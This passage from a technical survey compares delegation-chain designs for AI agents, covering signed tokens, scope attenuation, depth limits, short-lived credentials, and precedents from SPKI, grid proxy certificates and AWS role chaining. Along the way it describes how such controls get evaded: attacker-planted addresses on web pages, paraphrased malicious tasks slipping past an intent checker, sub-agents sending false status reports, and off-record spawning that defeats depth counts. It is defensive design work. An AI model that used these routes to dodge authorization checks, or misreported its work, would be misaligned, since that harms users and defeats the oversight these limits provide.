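The file server can identify the user the request is for, but the access token identifies neither agent. Only the person server's records connect the research agent to the orchestrator. AAuth doesn't allow sub-agents to have their own sub-agents, so either the search worker would have to be a second child of the orchestrator, or the research agent would have to operate as an independent agent.

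Earlier versions of AAuth carried the chain in an "act" claim. Hardt removed it because it "served no reader". The service can already identify the caller from the signed request, and it has no relationship with the agents further up the chain and no way to evaluate them. The claim also revealed to every service which tools the user worked with. This is a reasonable privacy argument, and it fits the rule in RFC 8693 that earlier actors must not affect access decisions. The drawback is that an investigator at the file server has to ask the person server what happened. If the person server is wrong, compromised or out of business, the file server has no independent record of the chain.

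*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) combines a central record with tokens that the agents carry. To start the search worker, the research agent requests a token from a central service. The service checks that the worker's scope is no wider than the research agent's, that every policy constraint from the original grant still applies, and that the new task is consistent with the user's request. It then signs the token, which agents cannot do themselves, and stores a copy.

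Each SentinelAgent token contains the hash of its parent. To reconstruct the chain behind a query, an investigator looks up the worker's token in the service's store, uses the parent hash to find the research agent's token, and repeats this until reaching the user. Changing an old token would alter its hash and break the link to its child. Patil intends the design for US government agencies, where one trusted service may be acceptable. Companies that share a delegation chain would first have to agree on who operates the service.

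### How HDP and AgentCap differ

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) records authorization but does not try to limit it. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a token that contains a header (with the expiry time and session), the person who authorized the task, the scope, the list of hops and a root signature. The scope includes the person's intent in ordinary language, and each hop includes the agent's name, the time and a summary of the action.

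The root signature *r* covers the header, the person, the scope and an empty list of hops. Each hop signature then covers the root signature and everything added since. If *h*ₙ is the record of hop *n* and *s*ₙ its signature, then

*s*₃ = Sign(*r*, *h*₁, *s*₁, *h*₂, *s*₂, *h*₃).

If someone alters *h*₁, the signatures *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ all fail. But no later signature covers the last hop, so the search worker could delete its own entry and present a chain that ends with the research agent, and the remaining signatures would still be valid. Biscuit prevents this by withholding the earlier private key.

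An HDP verifier checks seven things: the version, the expiry time, the root signature, the numbering of the hops, the hop signatures, the number of hops and the session. None of these checks compares the requested action with the scope. If the search worker asked to send an email, all seven checks could pass, and the mail service itself would have to read the scope and refuse the request.

In version 0.1, every signature uses the same issuer's key, so the hop signatures do not prove which agent added which hop. Dalugoda argues correctly that an attacker cannot fabricate a hop without the issuer's private key, but this protection depends on who has the key. If each agent holds a copy, any of them can rewrite the whole chain. If agents must ask the issuer to sign, extending the chain requires a connection to the issuer, although verifying the chain does not. A planned second version would give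 agents separate keys.

AgentCap is much stricter. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, place a policy engine and a gateway between the agents and their tools. The policy engine issues a signed token for one action on one resource, with a limit on the number of calls. An agent may delegate the token within the same session, and signs that hop itself. If *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* the remaining depth, and a prime marks the child's values, the child's token must satisfy

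*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

Each token's action and resource stay fixed, so an agent narrows its child's authority by choosing which tokens to pass on. The orchestrator would hold separate tokens for searching, reading the supplier files and sending email. It would delegate the first two to the research agent, which would delegate only the search token to the search worker. The gateway checks the chain from the worker's token up to the policy engine's signature, including whether anyone has revoked a token in the chain.

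| Design | Who signs | What is checked | Must authority narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | The user's system signs the authority block, and each delegating agent signs its own block | All signatures and the conditions in every block | It may stay the same or shrink |
| HDP | The issuer's key makes every signature in version 0.1 | Signatures, numbering and number of hops, expiry and session | No, HDP only records the scope |
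| SentinelAgent | A central service signs every token | Scope, policy constraints and intent before signing, and each tool call afterward | Scope may stay the same or shrink, and policy constraints may only be added |
| AgentCap | The policy engine signs the first token, and each delegating agent signs its hop | Every hop, revocation, remaining calls, the agent presenting the token and the requested action | Action and resource stay fixed, calls and lifetime may not grow, and remaining depth must fall |

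Of the four, HDP requires the least infrastructure, but a valid HDP token is the weakest evidence that a service should allow an action. For the supplier report, AIP and AgentCap would both stop the search worker from reading files if every route to the files passes through a verifier.

### The dispute over attenuation

AIP, SentinelAgent and AgentCap all prevent a child from having more authority than its parent. AAuth deliberately has no such rule for chains of services. Hardt gives the example of a flight booking service that needs permission to charge a card through a payment processor, which neither the user nor the user's agent could do directly. This permission isn't a subset of the permission to book a flight, so a strict subset rule would block an ordinary purchase. Instead, the person server evaluates each hop against the user's mission, a description of the task in ordinary language,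 and can refuse requests that fall outside it. The August version of the draft, *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), describes this approach as more flexible than "algebraic attenuation rules".

The most direct reply comes from Rampalli (2026), in *PEDIGREE*, another Internet-Draft. It objects that AAuth "explicitly rejects scope attenuation" and that sub-agents typically inherit all of their parent's authority. PEDIGREE enforces narrowing twice, when the parent creates the child's token and when a service verifies it. The rule is that for every action and resource,

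child's policy permits it ⇒ parent's policy permits it.

If the child's policy uses Cedar, Amazon's policy language, the software must also generate a proof of this, which may accompany the token. The operator also sets a policy that limits every agent, so a request must satisfy both that policy and the parent's grant.

Other drafts take the same position. Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, requires the verifier to check every link and reject the whole chain if any link widens the authority. The case for such rules is that a verifier can apply them mechanically, without understanding the task or contacting the user's server, so a deceived research agent cannot persuade it to accept a delegation that exceeds the agent's own authority.

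Rampalli does not address the payment example, but the example has an answer. The booking service has its own account with the payment processor, and its right to charge cards comes from that account. It needs the user's consent only to spend a certain amount on a flight. If the user's grant includes that amount, the purchase stays within the grant. The same applies if the search service in the supplier example looks something up in a paid database at its own expense. A rule that compares permission names at two unrelated services would wrongly reject both cases. Separating the user's authority from the service's own would avoid this, although somebody would have to translate between the services' terms.

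Sub-agents are an easier case because a newly started research agent has no authority of its own. The two sides are also closer here than the drafts suggest, because Rampalli was responding to the March 2026 version of AAuth when he objected that it gave sub-agents no identity. The September version does give them one, and it has the person server evaluate a sub-agent's request against the parent's grant, as if the parent had made the request. If the grant doesn't cover the request, the person server asks the user. The parent may narrow the sub-agent's access further, but an orchestrator that never does so would give the search worker access to everything the orchestrator can reach.

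For chains of services, AAuth relies on the judgment of the person server. The blog post *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer* praises the protocol's basic design but observes that two systems may enforce the same mission differently because each interprets the text itself. Hardt accepts that no fixed vocabulary could settle whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip, and allows an AI agent to make such decisions for the user. Surapani and colleagues, who consider language models unreliable for authorization, would presumably object. A system can apply both a subset rule and a judgment about the mission, and there is little reason to give up the subset rule for sub-agents.

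### What a valid chain does not show

A valid chain can show that authority passed from the user to the search worker in permitted steps, but it provides little evidence of whether the worker is doing what the user wanted.

Suppose the user writes "check the suppliers' addresses, but do not contact them", and the orchestrator tells the research agent to "confirm the suppliers' addresses". An AIP block containing the orchestrator's instruction would pass every check, because the context field only has to be non-empty. If the research agent has access to email, it might then write to the suppliers, and the record would be intact even though the orchestrator had left out the restriction.

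HDP and AAuth at least preserve the original wording. HDP's root signature covers the user's intent, and AAuth identifies each mission by the hash of its text, so later changes to either can be detected. An auditor can compare the original with what the agents did. HDP leaves that comparison to the application, while AAuth assigns it to the person server.

SentinelAgent tries to automate the comparison. It searches each new task for suspicious words, then uses a small language model to judge whether the task contradicts the user's request. It sometimes overrides a finding of contradiction if the task looks like routine work. The model detected 1.7% of malicious tasks before any special training and 88.3% after Patil trained it on 190 examples of government delegation. But the intent check let through 20 of 23 carefully paraphrased malicious tasks. A test for contradiction is also poorly suited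 to the supplier example, because "confirm the addresses" leaves something out without contradicting the user's request.

The stated purpose of an action may also be false. AgentCap requires the agent to declare an intent from a list that the policy allows, such as paying a bill. Suresh and Gao do not trust this declaration, since the model supplies it and an attacker may have manipulated the model. The declaration is still useful because a token issued for one purpose does not work for another. Dalugoda acknowledges that HDP, similarly, cannot detect a misleading action summary attached to a genuine hop.

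AgentCap therefore also checks where important values came from. A policy can require that an email's recipient appear in the user's instructions or another trusted source. If the search worker finds an attacker's address on a supplier's website and the orchestrator tries to send the price list there, the policy engine blocks the email. This addresses a form of the return-path problem that the delegation chain alone does not catch. It works only if the policy's author has correctly marked which sources to trust and which values to protect. An attacker who changed only the email's content would pass this check.

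A signed result can also be wrong. The completion block in the supplier example contains a hash of the worker's findings, which proves that nobody has changed them since the worker signed. It doesn't prove that the addresses are correct or that the search cost 3 cents. AIP lets the delegating agent or an outside party add a signature after checking the result, but doesn't require it, and a second signature adds little if the check was poor. In the experiments by Triedman and colleagues, orchestrators acted on false status reports from their own sub-agents. An orchestrator that accepts a false report could also sign it. PEDIGREE has labels for results that a tool, another agent or a person has verified, but the agent that did the work signs the block containing the label. "Human verified" is therefore only that agent's claim unless the verifier also demands evidence from whoever did the checking.

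Finally, the designs assume that each delegation has one parent. An AIP chain is a single sequence of blocks, a SentinelAgent token contains one parent hash, and an HDP hop refers to one earlier hop. Real tasks can have several parents. For example, a purchasing manager might authorize an agent to read supplier files, and a finance manager might authorize the same agent to read payment records, so that it can combine both in one report.

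HDP can record two people's approval of the same task. The first person issues a token, the second issues another that refers to it, and a verifier checks both. The tokens don't specify what the agent may do when the two grants differ. Suppose the purchasing manager grants permissions *P* and the finance manager grants *F*. Limiting the agent to *P* ∩ *F* may leave it with no permissions, because neither manager granted both kinds of access. Giving it *P* ∪ *F* lets it produce a report that needs both, but recreates the confused deputy problem, since the agent could use the finance manager's access to answer a question from the purchasing manager. To prevent that, the agent would have to specify which grant it is using for each request, and the verifier would have to track what the agent does with the combined results.

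## Limits on delegation depth

In the supplier example, the search worker has already used the last of the three hops the user allowed. Whether it can still start another agent depends on who counts the hops and what that party can refuse.

### Who counts and who refuses

Most token designs fix the maximum in the first token. For AIP, Prakash sets the default at 3 delegation blocks. Each service that receives the token checks the chain and rejects it with a "depth exceeded" error if it is too long. An agent can't raise the maximum, because the user's system signed it.

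*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) adds the current delegation depth to every token. The first token has a depth of 0, and a holder may derive a child token only while its own token's depth is below the maximum. The verifier can check the whole chain without contacting the issuer. *Agent Delegation Chain* also uses the current depth and the maximum, and does not let a child token raise the maximum.

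AgentCap instead counts down the remaining depth, and a parent may lower it by more than one. An orchestrator with a remaining depth of 5 can give the research agent a depth of 0 if the task doesn't need further delegation.

A central service can also keep the count. In relationship-based access control, the service stores facts such as "this user delegated to this agent" as links in a graph. It allows a request if a path of links connects the agent to a user who has access. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a bound *K* on the length of that path, where *K* = 0 forbids onward delegation and *K* = 1 permits one further hop. Their policy language has no general way to count links, so the designer must write a separate relation for each distance from the user, up to *K*. This is practical only when *K* is small and fixed, and Ibrahim and Li leave it out of their core model.

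All of these methods reject requests, but they don't prevent an agent from starting. A fourth agent below the search worker could still run, use up paid model time and return text to its parent. It would fail only when it sent a service a request that required a valid token.

A runtime can enforce the depth limit before a model requests another agent, by removing the tools for making that request. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, describes a runtime that disables its collaboration tools at the maximum depth. Claude Code likewise withholds its tool for starting agents, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

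Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, place the check in a protected component called the kernel, which holds the agents' private keys. When a parent requests an identity for a child, the kernel verifies the parent's own chain, confirms that the child's permissions are a subset of the parent's, and checks the depth. Only then does it generate a key pair for the child. The effective limit is

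*d*(effective) = min(*d*(kernel), *d*(request)).

With a kernel ceiling of 5, a request for 3 gives a limit of 3, and a request for 10 gives a limit of 5. A request can therefore lower the limit but never raise it above the ceiling. This guarantee depends on the kernel, which Zou and colleagues assume is safe even from an attacker who controls the agent's program. They present a design and leave performance tests to later papers.

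*L3M* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that extend themselves. The runtime refuses any request for too much authority instead of reducing it to fit the limit. This helps with planning, because an orchestrator that asked for ten levels of delegation and silently received five might plan a tree of sub-agents it cannot build.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six limits on a session, including limits on delegation depth, irreversible effects and data sensitivity. The infrastructure tracks all six, agents cannot negotiate them, and they can only decrease along the delegation chain.

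The same number can mean different things in different designs. The table gives the setting that would allow the supplier chain and nothing deeper.

| Design | What the limit counts | Setting for the supplier chain | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | Delegation blocks after the user's grant | 2 | The verifier refuses the request |
| Niyikiza's tokens | Tokens derived from the first one | 2 | The verifier refuses the request |
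| HDP, March version | Recorded hops | 3, if every agent adds a hop | The verifier refuses the token |
| Relationship graph | Onward delegations after the user's first | 2 | The permission service refuses the request |
| InterSAGE | Levels of child identities | 2, if the orchestrator is at level 0 | The kernel refuses to create an identity |

A user who wants three hops and accepts AIP's default of 3 therefore allows four. The search worker could start another agent, and the new agent's token would be valid.

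### When the hops run out

In the March version of HDP, the user's signed scope can include a maximum number of hops. A long task may reach this limit before it is finished, in which case Dalugoda lets the issuer create a new token that refers to the old one. The new root signature covers that reference, so an auditor can follow the task from one token to the next.

However, the new token starts with an empty chain, so the hop count restarts. With a limit of three hops and two renewals, the supplier task could involve nine hops, and none of the verifier's seven checks adds up the chain lengths of linked tokens. The limit works as a checkpoint if the issuer asks the user before each renewal, but if the issuer renews automatically, it restricts only the length of each token's chain.

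The October draft of *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) drops enforcement and forbids services to grant or refuse any action on the basis of an HDP token. Dalugoda argues that a second access check alongside the system's own gives attackers another target, and that the main system may mistake its refusals for faults. A record can still include a maximum number of hops, but a service may not refuse a request because the chain exceeds it. HDP is now only a lineage record, which investigators can use to see how deep a chain went, although the reference software still performed the older checks when the draft appeared.

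*AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, involves a person much earlier. It sets a configurable maximum depth of five, and the person at the top of the tree must sign each sub-agent's certificate and policy before the sub-agent can exist. A parent cannot approve a sub-agent's requests on the person's behalf. Requiring these signatures would stop runaway spawning, but the run on Fermat's Last Theorem would have needed 999 of them for its helpers.

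### The SPKI debate

In the 1990s, the internet working group designing the Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI) argued over depth limits. An SPKI digital certificate gives a permission directly to a cryptographic key, and the keyholder can pass the permission on by signing another certificate, without involving the owner of the resource. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz et al., 1999) records that the group was split between three options: no control over further delegation, a yes-or-no flag, and an integer that set the maximum depth.

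The case for no control was that a ban on delegation would not work. A keyholder who may use a permission but not delegate it can still lend out the private key or run a proxy service that signs requests for somebody else. A ban might even encourage people to share keys, which is worse practice than delegating openly.

Supporters of the flag replied that an issuer sometimes needs to forbid delegation. Their example was a US Commerce Department key authorized to declare cryptographic software exportable. The department might delegate that authority to manufacturers, but it would not let them pass it to other companies because it would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer.

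The original design used an integer to set the maximum delegation depth. Its supporters wanted to control how far a permission could spread, and a depth limit seemed a natural way to do it.

The group chose the flag. Under the final rule, a keyholder may use any permission it receives and may delegate all or part of it if the flag is set to true. Ellison and colleagues concede that the argument for no control has "logical appeal", but answer that people may value their private keys too much to lend them, or may keep them in hardware that prevents copying. Neither of these would stop a keyholder from running a proxy service, though a lack of network connectivity might.

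The group rejected the integer mainly because nobody could predict the right depth. A keyholder might always need one more level, for example to create a temporary signing key for a laptop. The group also doubted that the integer would achieve its purpose, because nothing limited the width of the delegation tree. A keyholder at any permitted level could issue any number of certificates.

A military example in the same document shows where a flag works well. The Secretary of Defense holds the right to delegate all access through a firewall and passes it down the ranks. Eventually an enlisted man receives permission to use one protocol but not to delegate it. The chain can be as long as the organization requires, and a superior decides where it ends.

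### The same objections applied to AI agents

A runtime can prevent some key lending that SPKI could not. If the kernel holds the private keys, as in InterSAGE, a misled research agent has no key to give away. AIP's parent-generated keys and ordinary bearer tokens offer less protection.

The proxy objection is stronger for agents than it was for people. A research agent with file access can read a file for an agent that has none, and the file server receives only a valid request from the research agent. As with the return-path problem, a depth limit can control which agents hold authority, but not which agents influence how that authority is used. Cutting agents' connections doesn't help either, since most agents need them to do their work.

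Depth is at least as hard to predict for agents as it was in SPKI, because an agent may work out how to divide a task only after starting it. But a wrong guess does less harm. A runtime that refuses another hop can return an error, and the agent can then do the work itself or ask the user to allow a longer chain.

*LCM* (2026), a design for managing the context of language models, limits delegation without needing a fixed maximum depth. It aims to stop an agent from handing its entire task to a copy of itself, which does the same, so that the chain grows without any work getting done. Each nested delegation must hand over strictly less than the caller's own responsibility. If tasks cannot keep shrinking forever, every chain must end. The rule exempts the first agent and read-only agents that cannot start others. *LCM* reports no runaway delegation in its own evaluation. The rule's weakness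 is that tasks described in ordinary language have no agreed size, so a model may describe the same job as a smaller one. The rule also doesn't limit how many sub-agents each agent can start.

Agent systems differ most from SPKI in how well they can limit width. In SPKI, a keyholder could sign certificates offline, and no central party saw how many existed. A runtime that starts every agent can count them and refuse to start more. This advantage disappears if agents can derive tokens offline, as Niyikiza's design and AIP allow. A verifier then sees one chain at a time, as in SPKI, and cannot tell how many siblings the search worker has.

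Another argument for the integer is stronger now than it was in 1999. With a flag, each party in the chain decides whether the next may delegate. A research agent that has just read a hostile web page cannot be trusted with that decision the way the Commerce Department can. If the agent leaves the flag on for its children, and they do the same, the chain has no limit. An integer in the first token limits the chain's depth regardless of what the agents in the middle decide.

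The flag remains useful at the bottom of the tree, and some designs extend it. *L3M* defines three levels of permission to start agents: none, temporary children only, and lasting children. The runtime retires temporary children when the call that started them returns, so the middle level limits how long the tree persists, which neither a plain flag nor an integer does.

### Depth, fan-out and the size of the tree

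The width objection is easy to quantify. Suppose each agent starts *b* sub-agents and the limit allows *d* levels below the orchestrator. The largest possible number of sub-agents is

*N* = *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ = *b*(*b*ᵈ − 1) / (*b* − 1).

With five children per agent and three levels, that is 5 + 25 + 125 = 155.

| Children per agent | Levels below the orchestrator | Maximum number of sub-agents |
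|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 155 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,905 |
| 50 | 2 | 2,550 |

The supplier user's limit of three hops includes the hop to the orchestrator, so it allows two levels of sub-agents below the orchestrator. AIP's default of 3 allows three levels, and the greatest depth Prakash recommends allows five. If each agent can spawn five sub-agents, lowering the limit from five levels to three removes 96% of the possible sub-agents. But a two-level tree with fifty sub-agents per agent can have about 16 times as many sub-agents in total as a three-level tree with five per agent.

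A depth limit therefore bounds the size of a tree only when combined with a limit on fan-out that counts every child an agent ever starts. A cap on the number running at once, such as the default of five parallel sub-agents in the framework described by *EffGen* (2026), is not enough, because an agent can start more as soon as earlier ones finish.

### A fixed pool of identities

A limit on the total number of agents is more direct, because it holds for any shape of tree. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, built one into EvoTrias, a system in which coding agents repeatedly try to improve a program. In the main experiments, EvoTrias allowed 50 attempts at a new version, with four running at a time. It rations them as follows:

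1. A control component creates a batch of task identities, up to the number of agents allowed to run at once and within the total for the whole run. It tells the orchestrator how many agents to start.
2. When the orchestrator starts an agent, a hook (a small program that the runtime calls at set moments) intercepts the request. The hook takes the next identity from the pool and writes it into the new agent's instructions.
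3. When an agent stops, the hook records whether its task succeeded or failed. The control component can then create another identity if any remain in the total.

If the orchestrator starts more agents than it should, the pool runs out and the extra agents receive no identity, so the limit works without the orchestrator's cooperation. Agents cannot choose their own identities because the hook uses the runtime's records to determine which task each agent belongs to. A lock prevents two agents that start at the same time from taking the same identity. Unused identities count against the next batch, so the orchestrator cannot save them up.

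As described, the hook denies an extra agent an identity but does not stop it from starting. The agent could still run and cost money, although it would not count as one of the 50 attempts. For the supplier report, the file server and the mail service would also have to refuse agents without an identity. EvoTrias has one orchestrator with a single level of agents below it. Ai and colleagues measured how well it improves programs, but they did not test the pool against an orchestrator trying to bypass it.

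In a deeper tree, all the agents would have to draw on the same pool. A pool of ten could then support ten workers under one orchestrator or a single chain of ten agents, so a user who also wants short chains still needs a depth limit. A shared spending limit similarly bounds the tree, but it caps the total money spent instead of the number of agents.

### How a count is lost

Every method above works only if the party keeping the count learns of each delegation. An agent with permission to run programs can start another agent as an ordinary program outside the runtime, which then records a command but no new hop. If the new agent uses its parent's credentials, a verifier cannot tell the two apart. Dalugoda's October draft lists "off-record delegation" among its security considerations. As with excess authority in general, the remedy is to run the agent in a sandbox that can reach services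 only through a gateway. The agent can still start a program, but the gateway can attribute every request from the sandbox to that agent and apply the agent's limits.

Even within a runtime, some sub-agents may bypass a limit. In Claude Code, forked and resumed sub-agents count toward the cap on concurrent agents, but the cap doesn't block them, so the number running can exceed the maximum.

The count may also stop at the boundary of an organization. Suppose the research agent asks a credit agency's agent to assess a supplier. If the agency's agent extends the research agent's token, the chain continues and the next verifier can check its length. If it uses the agency's own credentials instead, it begins a new chain at zero, and the user's limit has no effect on the agents it spawns. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) writes that existing authorization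 mechanisms assume one trust domain and "a small number of delegation hops". A contract between the companies could set a limit, but the user's verifier could not enforce it.

Work can also pass between agents at the same depth. One search worker might leave a note in a shared folder asking another to check an address. The second worker does so under its own authority, so neither chain shows a delegation. Both workers are still at depth three after twenty such notes, so a depth limit cannot detect the exchange. A pool of identities at least limits how many agents can take part.

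### What depth useful tasks need

No study covered here shows how much delegation depth useful tasks need. The closest experiment concerns recursive language models, which answer questions about a long text by calling a model on parts of it. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) compared an ordinary model with versions that could make such calls one or two levels deep.

| Test | Model | No recursion | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
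|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact in a long text | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Finding one fact in a long text | Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG, a test of reasoning over long texts | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, a test of reasoning over long texts | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

The scores are percentages. The first level helped in only one of the four cases, and the second never helped. In the original work on recursive models, depth 1 improved OOLONG scores for three other models, including a rise from 44.0 to 56.5 for GPT-5. However, the recursive calls in these tests are calls to a model on pieces of text, not agents with their own tools and permissions.

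In principle, however, any fixed depth limit would rule out some problems. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a fixed number of levels gives a model no more power than managing a single context well, for example by summarizing it. If the depth can grow with the problem and the context can grow polynomially, recursive models can solve problems that require exponential time, while models without recursion can solve only those solvable in polynomial time. The theorem concerns very large problems and doesn't help an operator choose between three levels and five. It also leaves out two ordinary reasons for using sub-agents, saving time through parallel work and keeping permissions separate.

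*The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation in a commercial product with a depth limit. Success rates on delegation tasks ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 across six models. The researchers work for Writer, which makes both the product and the highest-scoring model, and they did not break the results down by depth. The rates still suggest why deep chains could be unreliable. If each delegation succeeded independently at those rates, a chain of three would succeed between 7% and 64% of the time. Real chains could do better if parent agents catch their sub-agents' mistakes, or worse if errors build up.

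In the Fermat run, one level of delegation was enough for a very large job, though researchers had fixed the roles in advance and a computer could check the result. Finding out what other tasks need would require a test that varies only the depth limit and keeps the agents, tasks and budget the same. Without such a test, AIP's default of 3 and AESP's maximum of 5 rest on judgment, so an operator who adopts either has reason to record how often agents reach the limit.

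## Short-lived credentials for each hop

A depth limit restricts how many agents in a chain can hold the user's authority, but how long each agent holds it depends on the lifetime of its credential.

### From key generation to expiry

Suppose an authorization server issues the search worker a credential that lasts five minutes. The credential goes through these stages:

1. The worker's runtime generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
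2. The runtime sends the server the public key, proof of the worker's identity and the research agent's token, which shows where the worker's authority comes from.
3. The server checks that the research agent's token is still valid and that it covers searching. It then signs a token containing the worker's public key, the search permission and an expiry time five minutes away.
4. For each query, the runtime signs the request with the private key and includes the current time and a number it uses only once. The search service checks the server's signature on the token, then uses the public key in the token to check the signature on the request.
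5. If the work takes longer than expected, the runtime asks for a replacement before the five minutes are up, and the server repeats its checks.
6. After five minutes, the search service refuses the token. Nobody has to notify the service, because the expiry time is in the token.

The fourth stage is proof of possession, and the one-time number also prevents an attacker from resending an old request. Prakash acknowledges that an AIP token alone does not prevent someone from capturing it and reusing it before it expires, and leaves that protection to the connection.

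### Who issues the credential

An authorization server can apply an organization's current policy each time it issues a token. A speaker profile from the conference organizer AI Engineer describes how Maida, who works on agent access at Keycard, uses token exchange this way. The server evaluates the user, the agent, the delegated permissions and the organization's policy before issuing a token, so it never issues a credential for a forbidden action that an attacker could then steal. This requires a request to the server at every hop.

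The second stage above requires the worker to prove its identity, but a program that has just started has no credential yet. Workload identity systems solve this by examining the program instead of requiring a secret. The best-known standard is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. A local component checks details such as the program's machine, user account or container. It then gives the program a short-lived certificate or JWT and replaces it automatically. A SPIFFE identity establishes which program is running, but not which user it is working for or what that user allowed, so the search worker would still need a token for its delegated permission.

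Prakash, whose AIP competes with SPIFFE, accepts that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees for stable programs inside a company's own infrastructure. He objects that it needs dedicated servers and issues certificates too slowly for short-lived agents. He offers no measurements of this speed, which depends on how quickly a particular installation can recognize a new program.

A parent agent can also issue the credential itself, without contacting a server. In AIP, parent agents do this for their sub-agents, and the credentials typically expire within minutes. The public key is also the sub-agent's identity, so if the parent replaces the key, the sub-agent appears in the logs as a different agent.

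| Issuer | What the issuer checks | Server needed at each hop | How to cut access early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization server or cloud token service | The delegated permission and current policy | Yes | Refuse renewal, or have services ask the server about each token |
| SPIFFE | Where and how the program runs | Yes, through a local component | Stop recognizing the program, so that renewal fails |
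| Parent agent | Whatever the parent's runtime chooses to check | No | Wait for expiry, unless verifiers consult a revocation list |

### Proxy certificates in grid computing

Scientists faced much the same problem in the 1990s, when they began to link computers at different institutions into grids. A job on a grid could start further jobs at other sites, and each one needed some of the user's authority. The Globus Project introduced software for this in 1997, and *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke, Welch et al., 2004) made its delegation method an internet standard, RFC 3820.

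In their example, an engineer named Steve submits a batch of file transfers from his laptop and then goes offline. The transfer service has to log in to several storage machines on his behalf, possibly hours later. Steve's long-term private key is on a smartcard, and he wants to enter his password only once.

An X.509 certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or machine. A certification authority normally signs it after checking the owner's identity, which takes far too long for a process that may run for ten minutes. A proxy certificate removes the authority from this step. Steve signs one for the transfer service, and the service can sign further ones for the storage machines. For each hop, the two sides do the following:

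1. The receiver generates a key pair and sends the delegating party a request with the new public key.
2. The delegating party checks the request and signs a proxy certificate, in which it can set the expiry time, a policy and a maximum path length.
3. The delegating party sends the certificate back.

Neither side sees the other's private key, so the method avoids the weakness in AIP's parent-generated keys, also without a server.

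The path length is a depth limit. A value of 0 means that the holder may not sign another proxy certificate, and a missing value means no limit. Tuecke and colleagues suggest using it so that an attacker who takes over one job cannot use that job's certificate to start jobs elsewhere. A service that receives a chain checks the path lengths, names, signatures and dates, and every certificate must be in date. If certificate *i* expires at time *e*ᵢ, the chain stops working at

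*e*(chain) = min(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ).

A child's certificate can therefore never outlast its parent's, whatever expiry time the parent writes into it.

The standard also lets a new process have rights of its own. Suppose Steve may use files A and B, his policy limits the proxy to files A and C, and a separate authority grants the proxy file D. The proxy's rights are then

({A, B} ∩ {A, C}) ∪ {D} = {A, D}.

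Hardt's payment example calls for the same separation between inherited authority and a service's own.

### What became of the delegation trace

A chain of proxy certificates shows the originating user and the number of hops, but not clearly who received each certificate, because each new name is only the parent's name plus a unique value. In Globus, that value was a hash of the new key.

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Proxy Certificate Profile*, an early draft by Tuecke, Engert and colleagues (2002), included an optional extension called DelegationTrace to fill this gap. The receiver would use a certificate it already had to sign a hash of the certificate it was willing to accept. The delegating party would then put the receiver's name and signature into the new proxy certificate. According to a note in the draft, the extension was very likely to change.

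The 2004 standard left out a delegation trace because Tuecke and colleagues could not agree on what it should contain. One option was to record only the identities of the issuer and the receiver. The other was to add the details of the delegation and the receiver's signed acceptance. They postponed the matter to a future revision, although they saw that a trace would let a service reject every chain that had passed through a machine it learned was compromised.

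The standard had short-lived credentials and depth limits but no full lineage record. To work for agents, the 2002 design would also have to let the runtime sign for a newly started search worker, which has no earlier certificate to sign with.

### What the Globus team learned

*X.509 Proxy Certificates for Dynamic Delegation*, by Welch, Foster and colleagues, reports that their team's proxy certificates lasted eight hours by default. The team had not implemented a way to revoke them and did not consider this urgent, because a stolen certificate would stop working the same day.

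Narrowing authority was much harder. Early versions almost always passed on all of the user's rights, because existing systems could then treat the proxy as the user. The standard allowed restricted certificates, but the team made little use of them. The library that checked a certificate had no way to check whether the application behind it could enforce a restriction such as "read this file only", so it could not safely accept the certificate. The team gave applications a way to declare which restrictions they could enforce, but each application had to be changed separately.

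The team also tried giving a proxy no inherited rights and granting it rights through separate certificates. But the encryption protocol the team used could not carry those certificates, and many systems could not enforce permissions finer than group membership.

Agent designers face the same difficulty. The search worker's credential can expire in five minutes if the supplier file server simply checks the time. Limiting the credential to one supplier's files works only if the file server, or a gateway in front of it, can enforce the limit.

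Generating keys was also slow. On a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 processor, a 1,024-bit key for RSA, the usual public-key method, took 0.176 seconds and a 2,048-bit key took 1.348 seconds, so an attacker could overload a service by repeatedly asking it to accept delegations. Globus Toolkit 3.0 used smaller keys to save time, which Welch and colleagues acknowledge is risky. An eavesdropper who records an encrypted file transfer can keep trying to break the key long after the certificate expires, when the file may still be confidential. Key generation time is no longer a serious obstacle, since systems can use elliptic-curve keys, which take far less time to generate. AIP uses them.

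### Role chaining on AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a form of hop-by-hop delegation in everyday use, called role chaining. A role on AWS is a set of permissions that a user or program can take on temporarily. The program requests the role from AWS's token service and receives credentials that expire. In role chaining, it uses those credentials to take on a second role.

AWS limits a chained session to one hour, even if the role otherwise allows sessions of up to 12 hours (*Methods to assume a role*). The shortest session a program can request is 15 minutes. If a program requests more than an hour in a chain, the request fails instead of returning a shorter session (*AssumeRole*).

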